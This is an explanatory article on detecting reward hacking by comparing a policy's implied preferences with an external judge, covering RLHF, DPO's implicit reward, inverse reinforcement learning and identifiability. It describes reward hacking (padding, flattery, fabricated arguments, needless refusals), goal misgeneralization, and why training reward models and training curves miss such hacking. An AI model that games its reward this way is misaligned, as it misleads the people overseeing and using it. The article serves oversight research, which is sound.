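# Using disagreement between a policy's implied values and an external judge as a warning signal

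## The policy, the judge and the idea of an alarm

In machine learning, a policy is a trained model that produces outputs or actions, such as a chatbot that answers questions or a program that plays a video game. Developers commonly finish its training with rewards, which are numbers that rate each output, and adjust the model to make highly rated outputs more likely. The resulting policy behaves as if it preferred some outcomes to others. Its implied preferences are the ranking of outcomes reflected in its probabilities or choices, whether or not anything inside the model represents a value.

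Rewards rarely measure exactly what developers want, so a policy's implied preferences can be wrong even when its rewards look good. One proposed warning sign is disagreement with a judge, a separate evaluator that scores the same outputs. The judge might be another model, a program that checks answers, or a person. If the policy favours one response and the judge favours another, one of them is probably wrong, and somebody should investigate the disagreement.

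### From comparisons to a score

The best-known training method for chatbots is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions and collect human judgements of its responses. They fit a reward model to those judgements, which gives any response a numerical score, and then train the language model to produce responses that score higher.

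The judgements are mostly comparisons: a rater sees two responses to one prompt and picks the better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, converts the picks into scores. It assigns every response *i* a hidden strength $r_i$ and sets the probability that a rater prefers *i* to *j* at

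$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \quad \text{where} \quad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When two responses have equal scores, raters prefer each one half the time. A response that leads by one point wins 73% of comparisons, and one that leads by two points wins 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

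The reward model's parameters are chosen to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For a prompt $x$ with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, training minimizes the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$. The loss is 0.13 if the model scores the chosen response two points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it two points below.

Only differences between scores matter, because adding the same constant to every score leaves every predicted probability unchanged (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). A score of 4 therefore means nothing without the scores of other responses to the same prompt. The fit is also never perfect. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023), drawing on work from 2022, reports that the best accuracy reward models reached on comparisons held out of training was usually 60 to 75%. Raters presumably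 account for some of the shortfall. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random one time in ten, however clear the case.

### Training against the score

Developers then train the policy $\pi$ to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, but they charge it for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model as it stood before reward training. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the objective as

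$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right).$$

The left-hand term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The right-hand term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions have separated, and $\beta$ sets its price. In practice developers sample a response from the policy, compute $\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, and average over many samples. A response that has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy contributes 2.3; with $\beta$ at 0.1, that costs 0.23 points of reward. (The same log ratio, times $\beta$, doubles as an estimate of what the policy has come to favour, called its implicit reward.)

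The penalty exists because a reward model is trained on a limited range of text. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as keeping the policy close to the training distribution. According to Lambert, it is still the most popular restraint of its kind in 2026. However, he thinks no restraint can fully solve the problem while the reward is a learned model.

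Some pipelines replace the human raters with AI judges, and in mathematics and programming an answer checker or a set of unit tests can supply the reward directly. Wang and colleagues argue that all of these share a weakness because each compresses a rich aim into a small signal. A reward model that supplies this signal is the training reward model, as distinct from any other reward model that might serve as the judge.

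### How a trained policy goes wrong

Reward hacking is raising the measured reward by exploiting its flaws, without doing what the designers wanted. If a call centre pays staff by the number of calls they close, some will hang up on difficult customers. In chatbots the usual symptoms are padding, flattery and a confident tone. Wang and colleagues say reward hacking is possible because the evaluator cannot tell some responses apart. It may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score, for example. An imperfect score does not by itself lead to hacking. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a single number can rank responses perfectly well for a particular task. The problem arises during optimization, which favours high scores whatever their cause, so an error that is rare in the original model's responses can become common in the trained policy's.

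Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model competently pursues, in new conditions, a goal that matched the intended one only during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a simulated world that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and learned to do so by following an expert bot. When the researchers swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it just as competently, even though it could observe the penalties it was collecting. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. They count that as a failure of capability, because the agent was no longer pursuing anything. Their definition requires only behaviour that amounts to doing some task well, not a goal represented inside the model. It also covers language models. Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, was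 given ten example dialogues that involved asking for two unknown values. When the next problem was 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it responded "What's 6?"

Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralization as a near-synonym of reward hacking, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes it from failures that begin with a flawed specification. The distinction is useful because reward hacking exploits a flawed reward, and the reward for the spheres was correct throughout.

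Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the inputs or outputs that occur in use. A driver who learned in a dry summer meets it on the first icy morning. A policy may cope with the shift, but it is what exposes a misgeneralized goal. Training against a reward model also causes distribution shift, because the policy changes and gives responses unlike those the developers used to fit the reward model. For example, when Christiano and colleagues trained an agent to play Pong using only comparisons gathered at the start of training, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and could keep up the same volley indefinitely.

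### Asking a second evaluator

Developers could count the policy's mistakes if they had correct labels, but often they have none. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) gives traffic control and the response to COVID as settings where the true reward may appear only sporadically or never. Scoring new responses with the training reward model does not make up for the missing labels. Lambert distinguishes overfitting, in which a model does worse on new examples of the same task, from over-optimization, in which it improves on the measure but the measure is wrong. New prompts can expose overfitting, but detecting over-optimization requires a different measure.

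Where correct labels are missing, the proposal is therefore to compare what the policy favours with what a second evaluator favours, and to inspect the cases where they disagree.

Lambert reproduces an early demonstration by Bai and colleagues from 2022. They split a set of preference data in half, fitted a reward model to each half and trained a policy against one of the two. At around 150,000 training samples, further gains on the training reward model stopped carrying over to the other. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar comparison with newer models. The training reward comes from a verifier that marks each response against a rubric, a list of criteria. The reference is the unanimous verdict on each criterion from a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The paper treats the panel as a stronger reference than the verifier but not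 as the truth, since its members match human experts about as well as human graders match one another. Because both rewards use the same rubric, a gap between them points to a problem with the verifier, but neither reward covers a requirement that the rubric omits. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) addresses such omissions by holding some proxies back from training and using them to test for requirements that the training proxy left unspecified.

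These comparisons are between two evaluators, with the training reward used as a proxy for what the policy favours. The alarm itself would instead use an estimate based on the policy's probabilities or choices, which may not match the training reward.

### Committees before chatbots

The use of disagreement as a sign of ignorance goes back at least to 1992, when Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, in *Query by Committee*, trained several "students" on the same data and asked the teacher only the questions that split the students evenly between yes and no. Their simplest example is the game of high-low, in which the learner looks for a hidden number between 0 and 1 by asking whether it lies above or below chosen points. Each student is a guess consistent with the answers so far. A point that divides the students evenly tends to lie near the middle of the remaining interval, so the answer eliminates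 about half of it. With a large committee, each question yields close to one bit of information and the error shrinks exponentially, whereas with random questions it falls only in inverse proportion to their number. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992), in *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee*, showed that a committee of two is enough for the exponential rate, provided the information gained per question stays above some positive bound. The analysis in *Query by Committee* assumed that some possible student matches the teacher exactly. On that assumption, an answer shared by every student consistent with the data must be right, but there is no such guarantee when a chatbot and a reward model agree.

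Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, used a committee, or ensemble, to measure uncertainty. They trained neural networks, typically five, on the same data from different random starting points, and defined disagreement as the summed KL divergence of the members' predictions from their average. Networks trained on handwritten digits gave less certain predictions for letters. But the members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. This is a shared error, in which several models make the same mistake on the same item.

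In 2017, Christiano and colleagues applied committees to reward models to choose which comparisons people should judge. They fitted three reward predictors, drew ten times as many pairs of video clips as they meant to show, and sent people the pairs on which the predictors varied most. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) gives the variance of the votes as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the fraction of the committee that favours one clip. The variance is zero for a unanimous committee and 2/9 for any split among three members. The results were mixed, with this selection doing worse on some tasks than picking pairs at random, and Christiano and colleagues called their method a crude approximation.

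In the work on choosing questions, when voters disagreed about an item, it went to someone who could supply the answer. The alarm handles disagreements the same way, but one of its two voters is the policy under suspicion.

### Four cases on a two-way choice

Suppose a prompt has two candidate responses and one of them really is better. The policy may favour either, and so may the judge.

| Policy favours | Judge favours | Alarm | What has happened |
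|---|---|---|---|
| Better response | Better response | Silent | Neither erred |
| Worse response | Better response | Sounds | The policy erred |
| Better response | Worse response | Sounds | The judge erred |
| Worse response | Worse response | Silent | Both erred |

The alarm sounds the same in both mixed cases, so it doesn't show whether the policy or the judge is wrong. Finding out takes a third source of evidence, such as a person with enough time or a check that is impractical to run on every case. When both favour the worse response, they agree and the alarm doesn't sound. The table also assumes that one response is better. If the two are equally good, or suit different people, the policy and judge can disagree even though neither is wrong. With three or more candidates, they can both be wrong and still disagree, so the alarm does sound for some joint errors.

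The alarm's usefulness depends heavily on the last row, as some arithmetic shows. If *a* is the policy's error rate, *b* the judge's, and *c* the share of choices on which both err, the alarm sounds on *a* + *b* − 2*c* of choices. It catches policy errors on *a* − *c* of choices and misses them on *c*. For example, a policy might err on 10% of choices and a judge on 30%, which is within the range Lambert and Calandra gave for reward models. If the errors are independent, *c* is 3%. The alarm then sounds on 34% of choices and catches seven in ten policy errors, but about four in five alarms are the judge's mistake. If the error rates stay the same but the judge is wrong wherever the policy is, the alarm still sounds on 20% of choices, but every alarm is false and it misses every policy error. Reward training pushes towards that outcome whenever the judge shares the training reward model's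 flaws, because the policy earned reward by exploiting those flaws.

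## Estimating what a trained policy prefers

Comparing a policy with a judge requires knowing which response the policy favours. A trained policy gives every possible response a probability rather than a score. If developers trained it with the penalized objective described earlier, a short calculation turns those probabilities back into the reward that would have produced them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) sets out the full calculation.

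### From probabilities back to a reward

For a single prompt $x$, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a quantity to minimize, and the two terms then fit inside one logarithm:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}\right].$$

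The bottom of that fraction is almost a probability distribution, except that it doesn't sum to one. Call its sum over all responses $Z(x)$ and divide by it, and the result is a proper distribution, $\pi^*$. The quantity to minimize becomes the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$, minus $\ln Z(x)$. Training cannot change $Z(x)$, which depends only on the prompt, the reference policy and the reward. The divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$ itself:

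$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

Each response starts with its reference probability, and the reward multiplies it. With $\beta$ at 0.1, every extra 0.1 points of reward makes a response 2.7 times as likely relative to the others. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two policies:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x).$$

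The first term on the right is the implicit reward. Nobody can compute the second in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. However, it is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's:

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}.$$

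Here is an invented prompt with only three possible responses and $\beta$ at 0.1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Policy probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90% | 0 | 66.9% | −0.03 |
| Padded | 9% | 0.1 | 18.2% | 0.07 |
| Flattering | 1% | 0.3 | 14.9% | 0.27 |

Every implicit reward is 0.03 too low because it omits the prompt term, but the differences between them are exactly right. The missing term varies from prompt to prompt, so we can't tell which response earned more by comparing an implicit reward of 0.27 on one prompt with 0.07 on another. Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards have the same best policy if they differ only by a term that depends on the prompt. Exactly one reward in each such family is a constant times a log-ratio, provided the reference policy gives every response some probability.

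The plain response in the table is still the policy's most common output, although its implicit reward is the lowest. The implicit reward measures how training changed the policy, so it leaves out habits inherited from the reference policy. If the reference policy already flattered users nine times in ten and reward training did not change that, the log-ratio would show no preference for flattery, and an alarm that used only the log-ratio would miss it. The policy's raw probabilities would show the habit, but every extra word or unusual phrase also lowers them.

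The derivation assumes that training reached the optimum and that the policy could represent any distribution. In practice, training stops early, and a neural network cannot change the probability of one response without affecting others. A policy that did reach the optimum would rank responses exactly as its training reward model does, including any flaws, which matters when choosing a judge. An outsider may not know $\beta$, but a wrong guess only rescales the differences and leaves the ranking intact. If the developers trained without a penalty, the formula does not apply, and the log-ratio only shows which responses became more likely.

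Rafailov and colleagues used the formula to train policies. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), puts the difference in implicit rewards into the usual loss for fitting a reward model and adjusts the policy to predict the raters' choices. The policy itself serves as the reward model, so no separate one is needed. Researchers can also easily test the log-ratio by checking a DPO policy's implicit rewards against comparisons held out of training.

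### Three methods and what they need

The log-ratio is one of three main ways to estimate a policy's preferences. Which of them is feasible depends mostly on access.

| Method | Access needed | Main cost | What it can compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability ratio | Probabilities from the policy and the reference policy | One scoring pass through each model per response | Responses to one prompt |
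| Fitted reward network | Sampled responses from both | Tens of thousands of prompts, plus training the network | Responses to one prompt |
| Repeated choices | Permission to ask the policy questions | Several questions for each pair | Any outcomes that words can describe |

Where it is available, the log-ratio takes the least computation. A language model gives each token (a word or piece of a word) a probability based on the text before it. The logs of those probabilities add up to the log-probability of the whole response. An evaluator computes this for the same text under both models, subtracts, and multiplies by $\beta$. The text can come from any source, so the evaluator can also measure how the policy rates a response that a person wrote.

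### Fitting a reward network to behaviour

Inferring a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, apply it to language models using nothing but samples. For each prompt they draw one response from the trained policy and four from the reference policy. They then train a separate network to identify the trained policy's response among the five. The network gives each response a score $R$, and its loss is

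$$-\ln \frac{\exp R(x,y^+)}{\exp R(x,y^+) + \sum_{j=1}^{4}\exp R(x,y_j^-)},$$

where $y^+$ is the trained policy's response and the $y_j^-$ are the reference policy's. A network that gives all five the same score has a one in five chance of being right and a loss of 1.61. If it scores the right response two points above the rest, its probability of picking it is 65% and the loss is 0.43.

This recovers a reward because of Bayes' rule. Suppose one of two candidates came from the trained policy and the other from the reference model. The odds that the first came from the policy are its probability ratio (policy over reference) divided by the second's. The best possible scores are therefore the log-ratios, plus a constant that can vary with the prompt. So the network estimates the same quantity as the first method, up to the factor $\beta$, without using either model's probabilities.

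Beigi and colleagues tested the reconstruction method on policies whose rewards they knew. They started from Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, used five existing reward models as the known rewards, and compared the reconstructed scores with the originals. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly, ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. (The paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum, but its results give it as the maximum.) The top tenth of responses under each set of scores also overlapped by 89 to 93%, which matters for spotting hacked responses because they tend to have high scores.

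The researchers then trained new policies on the reconstructed rewards. In GPT-4's comparisons, the new policies' responses beat the original policies' responses 46 to 49% of the time, close to the 50% expected of identical policies. DPO copied the original policy slightly better, but it does not produce a separate network that researchers can analyze. The correlation rose from 0.79 with 5,000 prompts to 0.89 with 50,000, but doubling the data from there did not improve it.

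The most useful of these numbers for an alarm is probably the accuracy on pairs. On average, the reconstruction put two responses in the same order as the original reward 86% of the time. A judge identical to the original reward would therefore disagree with the estimate on about 14% of pairs, and all of those alarms would come from estimation error.

Beigi and colleagues also used their network to detect hacked responses. They trained a sparse autoencoder, which represents the network's internal activity as a few active features from a large set. The network's final score is a weighted sum of that activity, so each feature raises or lowers the score by a definite amount. They then looked for features that contributed at least two standard deviations more than usual to the score in examples of hacked responses. The hacking score is the total contribution of those features.

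They report AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one, for which 50% is chance. The method scored 91% on a synthetic test of over-optimization, 88% on padded answers and 86% on needless refusals. The reward the policy had trained on scored 68 to 72%, and simple rules such as counting words scored 58 to 79%. The features were also fairly readable. The 22 that the method flagged for padding included restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like filler.

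Those results depend on having roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the hack, and Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that collecting them requires some idea of what the hacking looks like. Their AUROC figures therefore measure how well the method recognizes a known kind of hacking, not how well disagreement with a judge would reveal a kind that nobody had thought of.

### Asking the policy to choose

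The third method skips the policy's responses to ordinary prompts and asks it directly which of two outcomes it prefers. *Utility Engineering* (2025) puts many such pairs to language models and fits a number to each outcome. It uses a Thurstonian model, which treats the worth of an outcome $a$ as a draw from a bell curve with mean $\mu_a$ and standard deviation $\sigma_a$. The model predicts that the policy chooses $a$ over $b$ with probability

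$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are one unit apart and both standard deviations are one, the policy should choose the better outcome 76% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula is similar, but it has no separate spread for each outcome and so cannot mark some outcomes as ones the policy is inconsistent about.

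The number of questions grows quickly as outcomes are added. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) compares 144 scenarios, which make 10,296 pairs, and asking about each pair ten times takes 102,960 questions for one model. An interface that reports the probability of answering "A" or "B" would make most of the repetitions unnecessary. Choosing the pairs carefully also reduces the number of questions. *Utility Engineering* starts with a random selection of pairs in which every outcome appears equally often and fits a utility model to the answers. It then adds pairs of outcomes that have similar estimated means and few comparisons so far, and fits the model again. The committee methods of the 1990s used much the same idea, choosing the items on which committee members disagreed.

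Choices have two advantages over log-ratios. They need no reference policy, so they can also reveal preferences that existed before reward training, and they put every outcome on a single scale, with no unknown constant for each prompt. The accuracy of the fit also shows whether the policy has stable preferences to measure. If the fitted numbers predict its choices poorly, the policy has no consistent ranking to compare with a judge's. *How AI Systems Think About Education* uses the accuracy of the fit in this way, and cites a finding from *Utility Engineering* that the fit improves as models get larger.

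The weakness is that the policy answers questions about outcomes instead of producing them. A chatbot might consistently choose "the user hears an unwelcome truth" over "the user hears a pleasant falsehood" and still flatter a user who shows it a poem. Stated choices are indirect evidence of what the policy does, so it seems wise to check them against log-ratios or samples on at least some prompts.

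### How reliable the log-ratio is

Researchers have tested the log-ratio mainly by comparing two models trained from the same starting point on the same human comparisons. One is a DPO policy, whose implicit reward is used to score responses, and the other is an ordinary, or explicit, reward model, which has an extra output layer that gives the score directly. Researchers measure how often each model ranks the response that raters chose above the one they rejected.

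Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, ran this comparison with three models of two or seven billion parameters. On new examples from the training dataset, the implicit and explicit reward models performed about equally well, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On other datasets, the explicit model was ahead more than 90% of the time. The implicit reward's accuracy on these other datasets was 3 points lower on average and 7 points lower at worst, which is a modest loss for an estimate that takes little extra computation.

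Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained six models of one to eight billion parameters on either general chat or mathematics, and tested changes of wording separately from changes of subject. Their averages are below.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New examples of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
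| Chat | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New examples of the same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics in different wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward did badly when the wording changed, but it did no worse than the explicit model when the subject changed. After training on mathematics, its accuracy fell from 97% to nearly chance when the wording changed.

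Razin and colleagues explain this by working out how a training step on one pair of responses changes the score of a third response. In an explicit reward model, the change depends on how similar the responses' internal representations are, which tend to reflect meaning. In an implicit one, it also depends on whether the responses share tokens. Raising the probability of one word takes probability away from words that could have replaced it, including its synonyms. Training a policy to answer "Yes" can therefore lower the implicit reward of "Certainly".

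In their simplest experiment, they trained models to prefer four responses expressing agreement with a statement to four expressing disagreement, then tested them on paraphrases. The explicit models ranked every paraphrased pair correctly, while the implicit models were right about 2% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Training had therefore led the implicit models to rank almost every paraphrased pair backwards.

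An earlier explanation of the gap was that a policy has to learn to write good responses, which is harder than recognizing them. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but, in general, very hard to find. A model with a billion parameters never produced a correct route when asked for one, but it learned to rank correct routes above incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy on new networks, slightly better than the corresponding explicit reward model.

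The implicit reward is a log-ratio, so it measures relative change. If training raises the probability of a correct response from one in a trillion to one in a hundred billion, its implicit reward goes up, but the policy will still almost never write it. The implicit reward can therefore look excellent on supplied responses even when the policy's own outputs are all wrong. An alarm should score responses that the policy produces, not just a fixed test set.

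The two studies partly disagree. Lin and colleagues found that the implicit reward also did worse when only the prompts changed, from summarizing Reddit posts to summarizing news articles, whereas Razin and colleagues found no deficit when the subject changed. News summaries differ from Reddit summaries in vocabulary as well as topic, so surface wording may explain both results, but neither study isolates its effect in these comparisons. The studies also differ on ordinary new chat examples, where Lin and colleagues found almost no gap and Razin and colleagues found one of about ten points.

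A third set of results is much less damaging to the log-ratio than it sounds, because the results come from comparing the policy's raw probabilities. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) found that most leading open models of the time assigned the higher probability to the response people preferred in fewer than 60% of pairs. On one dataset, four well-known models did so in 40 to 42% of pairs, or 53 to 54% after an adjustment for length. That was 19 to 59 points below what perfect training would typically have achieved. Chen and colleagues point out that comparing raw probabilities is a different test from comparing log-ratios. They preferred it because raw probabilities determine what the policy writes.

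Their analysis explains how the two measures can disagree. Under perfect training, the odds between two responses are the reference policy's odds multiplied by $(\alpha/(1-\alpha))^{1/\beta}$, where $\alpha$ is the share of raters who prefer the first. If 60% prefer it and $\beta$ is 0.1, the multiplier is about 58. When the reference policy favours the other response by more than that, even a perfectly trained policy still favours it. Such leads are common with long texts, because small differences in each token's probability multiply. Over 200 tokens, an average difference of 0.1 in log-probability gives a lead of $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million to one. For DPO to reverse that, its loss on the pair would have to fall from 0.69 to 0.13. When Chen and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it initially ranked wrongly by the time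 it began to overfit, even though the log-ratios improved throughout.

All of these studies score the policy against human choices, but an alarm needs a faithful account of what the policy favours. If a policy's log-ratios conflict with the raters' choices, the policy may have learned the wrong preferences, which the alarm is meant to detect, or the log-ratios may be reacting to wording unrelated to the substance. The experiment with paraphrases suggests that the wording effect is common. A sensible precaution is to score several paraphrases of each response and trust the ordering only if most of them agree. Lin, Razin and their colleagues tested DPO policies trained on fixed pairs, and a policy that learned by trial and error from its own responses might rely on wording more or less than these did.

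### Hidden reasoning, long runs and missing probabilities

The derivation treats a response as a single piece of text with a known probability. Many models in use in 2026 first write out a chain of reasoning, often hidden from the user, and then an answer. The probability of the answer $y$ is then a sum over every reasoning path $z$ that could have led to it:

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,z).$$

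An evaluator can't list all the paths, so it has to sample some and average the answer's probability across them. This works badly if a few paths account for most of the total. Suppose nine paths in ten lead to an answer with probability 0.001 and the tenth leads to it with probability 0.8. The true probability is about 8%. Five samples will miss the important path 59% of the time, and the estimate will then be 0.1%. With $\beta$ at 0.1, that error changes the implicit reward by 0.44 points, more than the whole range in the three-response example. The evaluator must also estimate the reference policy's probability this way, which introduces separate errors.

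If the reward depends only on the answer, developers who can see the reasoning can, in theory, compute an answer's log-ratio from one sample. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of every reasoning path to that answer by the same factor, so the log-ratio of any one path together with its answer equals the log-ratio of the answer alone. In practice, training also changes how a model reasons, so different paths to the same answer will give different ratios. The spread among these ratios is a rough measure of how far the policy is from optimal.

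Estimating preferences is harder still for agents that work for hours, calling tools and reading web pages. If each token's log-ratio contained an independent random error of 0.1, the errors over a run of 50,000 tokens would add up to about 22, or 2.2 points of reward with $\beta$ at 0.1. Looking at single steps instead is difficult for a different reason, which *Beyond Imitation* (2025) helps explain. It shows that, for models trained to imitate text, the log-probability of a token is the sum of a reward and a change in "value", meaning how promising the position is for what comes next. A token can therefore be likely because it is good in itself or because it leads somewhere good. Over a whole response, the changes in value cancel except for a term that depends on the starting point, so the total is meaningful even though the individual terms are ambiguous.

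That cancellation requires that the token the model has just written determine the next position. It fails for an agent, whose next position also depends on what a website returns or what another player does. The total for a run then includes a leftover term for luck, so two runs at the same task can have different scores even if the policy's choices were equally good. An evaluator can avoid this by stopping a run at an important decision and comparing the actions available there. The history up to that point serves as the prompt, and its constant cancels as before. The comparison shows how the policy rates each action together with everything it expects to follow.

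Outsiders often lack the probabilities they need, because many commercial interfaces return only text or the probabilities of a few likely tokens. Companies also rarely offer access to the reference policy. An outsider can estimate the probability of a one-word answer by sampling many times and counting how often it appears. With a hundred samples, the estimate of a probability near one half will be within about 10 percentage points of the true value 95% of the time. Counting doesn't work for paragraphs, because a particular paragraph will probably never come up twice. The method of Beigi and colleagues doesn't need probabilities, but it does need samples from the reference policy. Without those samples, an outsider can use only one of the three methods, repeated choices.

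### Many rewards, one behaviour

Even perfect access to a policy would not determine which reward it optimizes. Some of the ambiguity is trivial. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behaviour as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and treats the difference as a choice of units. The unknown constant for each prompt is almost as harmless, as long as nobody compares rewards across prompts.

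Other kinds of ambiguity change what the reward appears to be about. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which rewards remain possible given unlimited data of various kinds. A central case is potential shaping, which adds a bonus when the agent enters a state and subtracts it when the agent leaves. For example, a robot rewarded for reaching a building's exit could also gain a point for every floor it climbs and lose one for every floor it descends. Ignoring any discount for delay, all routes from the same start to the same exit earn the same net bonus, so the robot's best route is unchanged. Someone who inferred the modified reward might conclude that the robot likes heights.

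Skalse and colleagues argue that such ambiguity matters only if the candidate rewards give different results in the intended use. By that standard, an alarm that compares complete responses to one prompt is fairly safe, because the usual ambiguities do not change the order of those responses. Predicting what the policy will do in new conditions is much riskier. In the experiment by Shah and colleagues, "follow the other bot" and "visit the spheres in the right order" explained the agent's behaviour equally well until the researchers swapped the bot.

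Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a mathematical basis for that kind of test. They study agents whose objective includes a bonus for varied behaviour, and prove that an observer can determine such an agent's reward up to a constant by watching it pursue that reward in sufficiently different environments or with two different discounts on future reward. The proof assumes that the agent acts optimally for its reward in each environment, but a policy that has met something unfamiliar may simply be making mistakes.

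Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how much depends on that assumption. They split behaviour into a reward and a "planner", which turns the reward into actions. Someone who always chooses the left-hand door may like that door and choose well, hate it and choose as badly as possible, or have no preference and go left out of habit. All three accounts fit every observation, and watching the person in more buildings does not help. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest account does not help either, because the account in which the person hates the door is about as simple as the one in which they like it, and an account with no preferences can be simpler than both.

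Their argument concerns people. Developers know more about a policy than anyone knows about a person's planner, because they chose the training method. The formula for the implicit reward in effect assumes that the planner makes higher-reward responses more likely. That rules out the perverse reading, but it still treats every departure from the ideal as a preference. If a policy gives the wrong date for a battle, the log-ratio looks the same whether training favoured that date or the policy never learned the right one.

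The word "values" calls for care because it suggests something that a policy would carry into new situations and act on there, and a log-ratio on familiar prompts is weak evidence of that. The term "implied preferences" doesn't imply this. Evidence that a policy has values in the stronger sense requires further tests, such as changing the situation, as Shah and colleagues did, or asking the policy directly for the response that the judge favours. If the policy can produce that response when asked but rarely does otherwise, ignorance probably isn't the reason.

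## Which failures show up as disagreement, and with which judge

The training reward model is the most convenient judge for the alarm, because developers already have it and it can score any response, but it is the worst one for catching reward hacking.

### Why the training reward model misses hacking

The formula for the implicit reward implies that, for a perfectly trained policy, the gap in implicit reward between two responses to the same prompt equals the gap in the training reward model's scores, including any errors in those scores. If the reward model adds half a point for flattery, so does the implicit reward. An alarm that compared the two would therefore not go off, however badly the policy behaved.

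Developers face the same difficulty with the graphs they watch during training. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) calls reward hacking "training-blind by construction" because the reward rises and the KL divergence stays within its limit, as in a healthy run. In all four main runs of *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the training verifier's score peaked at or just before the last checkpoint. In the two runs with a weak verifier, the score from the panel of stronger models peaked much earlier, but the training score gave no reason to stop at that point.

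In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked this divergence while training an eight-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, they graded the policy on a separate set of medical questions with both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost 20 times as much. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. It then declined while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak.

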